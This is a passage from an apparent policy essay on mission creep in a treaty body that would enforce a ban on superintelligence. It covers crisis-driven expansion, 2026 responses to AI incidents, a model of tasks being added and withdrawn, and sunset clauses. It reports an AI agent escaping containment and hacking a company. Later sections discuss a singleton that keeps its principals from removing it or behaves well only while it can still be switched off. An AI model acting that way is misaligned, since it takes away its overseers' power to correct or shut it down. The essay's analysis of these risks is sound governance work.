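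Restrictions could also outlast the danger that justified them. The drafters suggest lifting them once researchers have a long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. But they add that world leaders may want to require progress on other problems too, including unemployment and concentrated power. Unemployment never disappears completely, so a ban tied to it could remain long after the original danger had passed, as New York's rent controls did after the war.

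### The argument for a ratchet

A crisis ratchet begins with a shock that makes people demand action. Bostrom thinks a catastrophe could speed up the creation of a singleton, and notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. MIRI lists "an alarming crisis or near miss" among the developments that could suddenly make its treaty politically possible. So an AI enforcer would quite likely be created in response to a crisis. If so, the governments that founded it would already have granted it great authority once in an emergency.

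Next, a capable body already exists when another crisis occurs. Suppose the technical body is running in 2032, and a criminal group uses a small, legal AI model to help design a virus. The model is far below the treaty's limits and has nothing to do with superintelligence. The technical body already has inspectors in every large data center, a register of chips and secure channels for receiving intelligence. Under the draft, it can also test new models to decide whether the limits need changing, and the drafters expect these tests to look for dangerous abilities in particular fields. Governments would only have to let it act on the results for a second purpose, preventing this kind of misuse.

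Using the existing body would also cost less than building another. If, for example, a new biological inspectorate would cost $2 billion and take three years to set up, while the technical body could do the job for $200 million within six months, a frightened government would have little reason to wait. Software could make the difference larger, because an automated monitor that already reads data-center records can look for a second kind of activity without a second team of inspectors.

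If the technical body then catches the next group, its supporters can cite that success when they propose another task, as the WHO's supporters could after SARS. Failure may have a similar effect, since the WHO gained a larger emergency operation after its poor response to Ebola. Opponents would find it hard to show that the body was unnecessary, because ten years without superintelligence would look the same whether the ban had prevented it or nobody could have built it anyway.

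In this argument the members drive the growth, so removing the enforcer's ambition for power would not be enough to prevent a ratchet.

### What AI shocks have produced so far

Events in 2026 partly test the first step. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped containment during testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The White House was "monitoring" the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). By October, American lawmakers and legal experts were debating whether to hold companies liable for such hacks under existing law or write new law (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

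| Date in 2026 | Response | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| June | The US government asks for up to 30 days to assess advanced models before release | Voluntary |
| September | The United States and China agree to set up an incident channel | A promise to communicate |
| September | American technology executives sign an accord at the White House | Voluntary |
| October | Britain considers stronger cyber laws and reporting of near misses | No new power yet |
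| November | The UN Secretary-General calls for a global framework | A request to governments |

The June order came before the Hugging Face incident, so it can't have been a response to it. The order does not let the government approve or block a model's release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials finalized a testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On September 29, President Trump signed an order that replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal documents. Executives signed an accord the same day, which Leong's *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. Vice President JD Vance praised the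 administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

The American and Chinese presidents had met in Washington a few days earlier. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that they reached no formal agreement on AI. But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments promising a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The two countries were still developing the channel on November 12, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Like the notification convention that followed Chernobyl, the channel would pass on information without giving anyone the right to inspect or stop a project.

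In October the British government said it would explore changes to a cyber security bill and work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). On November 23 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, backed by independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI had helped attackers knock some government systems offline, and called for international rules (AIAIAI.FYI, *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI helped power cyber-attack*, 2026).

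None of these responses gave a government or an international body the power to stop anyone from training or releasing an AI system, so a shock involving AI doesn't automatically lead to new authority. But these incidents were small compared with a world war or a pandemic, and there was no international enforcer ready to take on new tasks. The argument for a ratchet is mainly about what happens once such a body exists. MIRI includes secure communication channels among the early steps towards its treaty, so the incident channel could be a beginning. It could also be as far as governments are willing to go, since on reactor safety they were willing to go little further than notification.

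### Reasons for doubt

Rival states may refuse to give the enforcer more work. Under the draft, a fundamental change needs the consent of both the United States and China, and neither would willingly approve a task that helped the other. A narrow mandate might also slow the enforcer's expansion. In Debre and Dijkstra's pandemic study, organizations with a specific task expanded much less often than general-purpose ones.

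However, rivalry between the two governments protects only the states that hold a veto. The two might well agree on tasks that mainly burden others, as the nuclear powers did when they supported stricter inspections of countries without nuclear weapons. After a terrorist attack, for example, both might want the technical body to search data centers in other countries for signs that extremists had used AI.

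People may also fear the enforcer more as it becomes more capable. Posner and Vermeule expected legislators to hesitate to grant a lasting power, and legislators would presumably hesitate more if the recipient could shut down data centers. Scher and colleagues concede that centralizing AI hardware and tracking researchers could help an authoritarian government. They argue that the present race is more dangerous, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. They also suggest safeguards, such as shared international control and narrowly defined authority.

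This answer supports creating the body, but it is a much weaker reason to add a task ten years later, when the race has stopped. Opponents of a new task would therefore have a better case than opponents of the original ban. They might still lose in a crisis, when people compare the enforcer with the immediate danger. Under the proportionality theory, their chances would improve later if they could show that the task had violated individual rights.

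A well-built AI system might also decline tasks outside its rules. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would share the faults of large bureaucracies, including the tendency to expand their own powers. If an AI enforcer lacked that tendency, it could avoid the mission creep that comes from staff. But members could still rewrite its rules. To prevent that, the system would have to refuse their instructions even when they had followed the proper procedure, and it might then also refuse necessary corrections, such as lowering the limit of 10²⁴ operations if better algorithms made that limit useless.

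Designers could let members change the numerical thresholds but not add new subjects. The draft makes a similar distinction between technical changes and amendments. But the distinction isn't entirely clear, because lowering a threshold far enough would put home computers under inspection.

### A model of tasks gained and withdrawn

How long the list becomes depends heavily on how often members take tasks back. Suppose that each crisis adds one task with probability 0.6, and that members withdraw each added task before the next crisis with probability q. The original short list stays the same. Let E(n) be the expected number of added tasks that remain after n crises and the withdrawals that follow them, starting from E(0) = 0. Then:

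E(n) = (1 − q) × (E(n − 1) + 0.6)

The number levels off when withdrawals cancel out additions, which happens at 0.6 × (1 − q) / q.

| Crises so far | q = 0.2 | q = 0.02 | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 18.7 | 30.0 |
| Eventually | 2.4 | 29.4 | No limit |

These probabilities are only illustrations, since nobody has measured them for an AI enforcer. If each crisis added a task with probability 0.24, roughly the share of organizations that expanded in Debre and Dijkstra's study, the first two columns would level off at 1.0 and 11.8 tasks. If every crisis added one, they would level off at 4 and 49. This large difference in how readily members grant tasks affects the totals less than a tenfold difference in how often they withdraw them.

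As the early rows show, if a crisis occurs every five years, the enforcer's first 25 years would hardly reveal whether its list of tasks will eventually level off or grow forever. After five crises, a body whose members rarely withdraw a task has 2.8 added tasks on average, compared with 3.0 for one whose members never do.

The model also assumes that members withdraw tasks one at a time. If they instead abolished all the added tasks at once with the same probability, the averages would be the same, but the list would typically grow steadily and then suddenly empty. With q at 0.02, it would empty once every 50 crises on average.

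Assuming a constant q may be too optimistic, because a body could become harder to restrain as it gains tasks. If q starts at 0.2 and halves after every crisis, the expected number of added tasks reaches 5.6 after ten crises and has no upper limit. Members would withdraw tasks fairly often in the early years, but the list would eventually grow almost as fast as if they never withdrew any.

### Taking powers back from a stronger body

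Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would remain stronger than the technical body. The body would have no armed forces, since the treaty leaves military action to states. Both governments would keep their own intelligence services, and the Council would control the body's budget. Either government could refuse to admit inspectors, as Iran has done, though it would risk retaliation from the other. Smaller members would depend on these two governments to restrain the technical body.

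Scher and colleagues mention several ways to make it harder to leave the treaty, though their draft adopts none of them. The United States and China could each install switches that permanently shut off the other's chip clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Governments could put important AI hardware in third countries, which could seize it if the owner left the treaty.

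The effect of such devices would depend on who controlled them. If Washington and Beijing each held a switch, they could restrain each other and could still overrule the technical body together. If the technical body, or an AI system acting for it, held the switches, a government that tried to take back a task could lose its data centers first, so its legal right to withdraw the task would be of little use.

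By Bostrom's definition, a singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, so it can also prevent its principals from removing it. He adds that a singleton might be perpetually stable if technologies such as surveillance and mind control let it stop internal challenges. In the model, q would then be whatever the singleton allowed.

A machine stronger than its principals might still give powers back if its designers had built it to do so, but it would be hard to know in advance whether it would. A machine that gave up a minor task in a trial, while people could still switch it off, might behave differently once they couldn't. It would also face no outside pressure. The European Union's court helped force changes to the Security Council's blacklist because the Council could not control the court. Bostrom notes that a badly run state may lose ground to its rivals or lose people to emigration,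 but a singleton has no rivals, and people would have nowhere else to go.

Members could also lose the ability to withdraw powers even if the enforcer did not resist. A government that had relied on it for twenty years might no longer employ people who could judge whether a task was still necessary. The government would have to ask the enforcer, and even an honest enforcer might overrate its own usefulness.

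### Limits that designers could add

Making tasks expire by default could make a large difference in a body that decides by consensus. Suppose that at each review the American and Chinese governments each have a 10% chance of wanting to end a particular task, independently of each other. Under the draft's rules for amendments, both would have to agree to repeal the task, and the chance of that is 1%. If the task had a sunset clause and both had to renew it, either could end it, and the chance would be 19%. With one review between crises, the expected number of added tasks would level off at 2.6 with sunset clauses, compared with 59.4 without them.

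A sunset clause on the original ban would be much riskier. One government could restart the race to superintelligence by withholding its vote, or threaten to do so to win a concession on trade. Putting expiry dates only on tasks that members add later would be safer. Even then, the benefit would disappear if both governments renewed everything out of habit, as American presidents have done with most of their emergencies.

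Rising majorities could help only if the Council grew, as the drafters expect, because on a council of two every decision already needs both votes. On a council of ten, requiring consensus would probably be too strict. If each member had an independent 10% chance of objecting, 65% of tasks would lapse at each review, including useful ones. The Council could instead follow Ackerman and require six votes to create a task, seven to renew it the first time and eight after that. Three members could then block a later renewal, which carries the same risk of bargaining as Ackerman's plan for Congress.

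Creating a separate body for each new task would remove the cost advantage of using the existing one. Governments would have to want a biological inspectorate enough to pay for it, and they could later close it without affecting the ban on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect governments to divide the provisions in their draft among several agreements, as they did with nuclear weapons. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point. Even so, Scher and colleagues' draft puts chip tracking, research controls and intelligence reports in divisions of one technical body and lets its Director-General create more divisions.

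The draft divides enforcement so that the technical body inspects, the Council decides whether someone has broken the rules, and states impose sanctions or carry out attacks. But the Council would also review attacks by its own members, and because it decides by consensus, a member could presumably block a finding against itself. Warning signs can also get lost between separate agencies. After such a failure, governments would probably want to merge the agencies, much as the WHO's members put its emergency work under a single chain of command after Ebola.

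Technical limits might last longer than political promises, because replacing hardware takes longer than passing a resolution. A device that could reveal only whether a chip was training an AI system or running an existing one would be useless for reading people's messages, whatever members later voted for. The draft calls for work on tamper-resistant devices that could make this distinction, but it states that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make verification much harder. That would put pressure on governments to give inspectors more general tools.

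Some of the proposed hardware would make expansion easier. A lock that stops a chip from running unless several governments keep approving it could enforce almost any rule about what people do with computers. If only software or policy limits how such a device is used, member governments could expand its use after the next crisis without replacing any chips.
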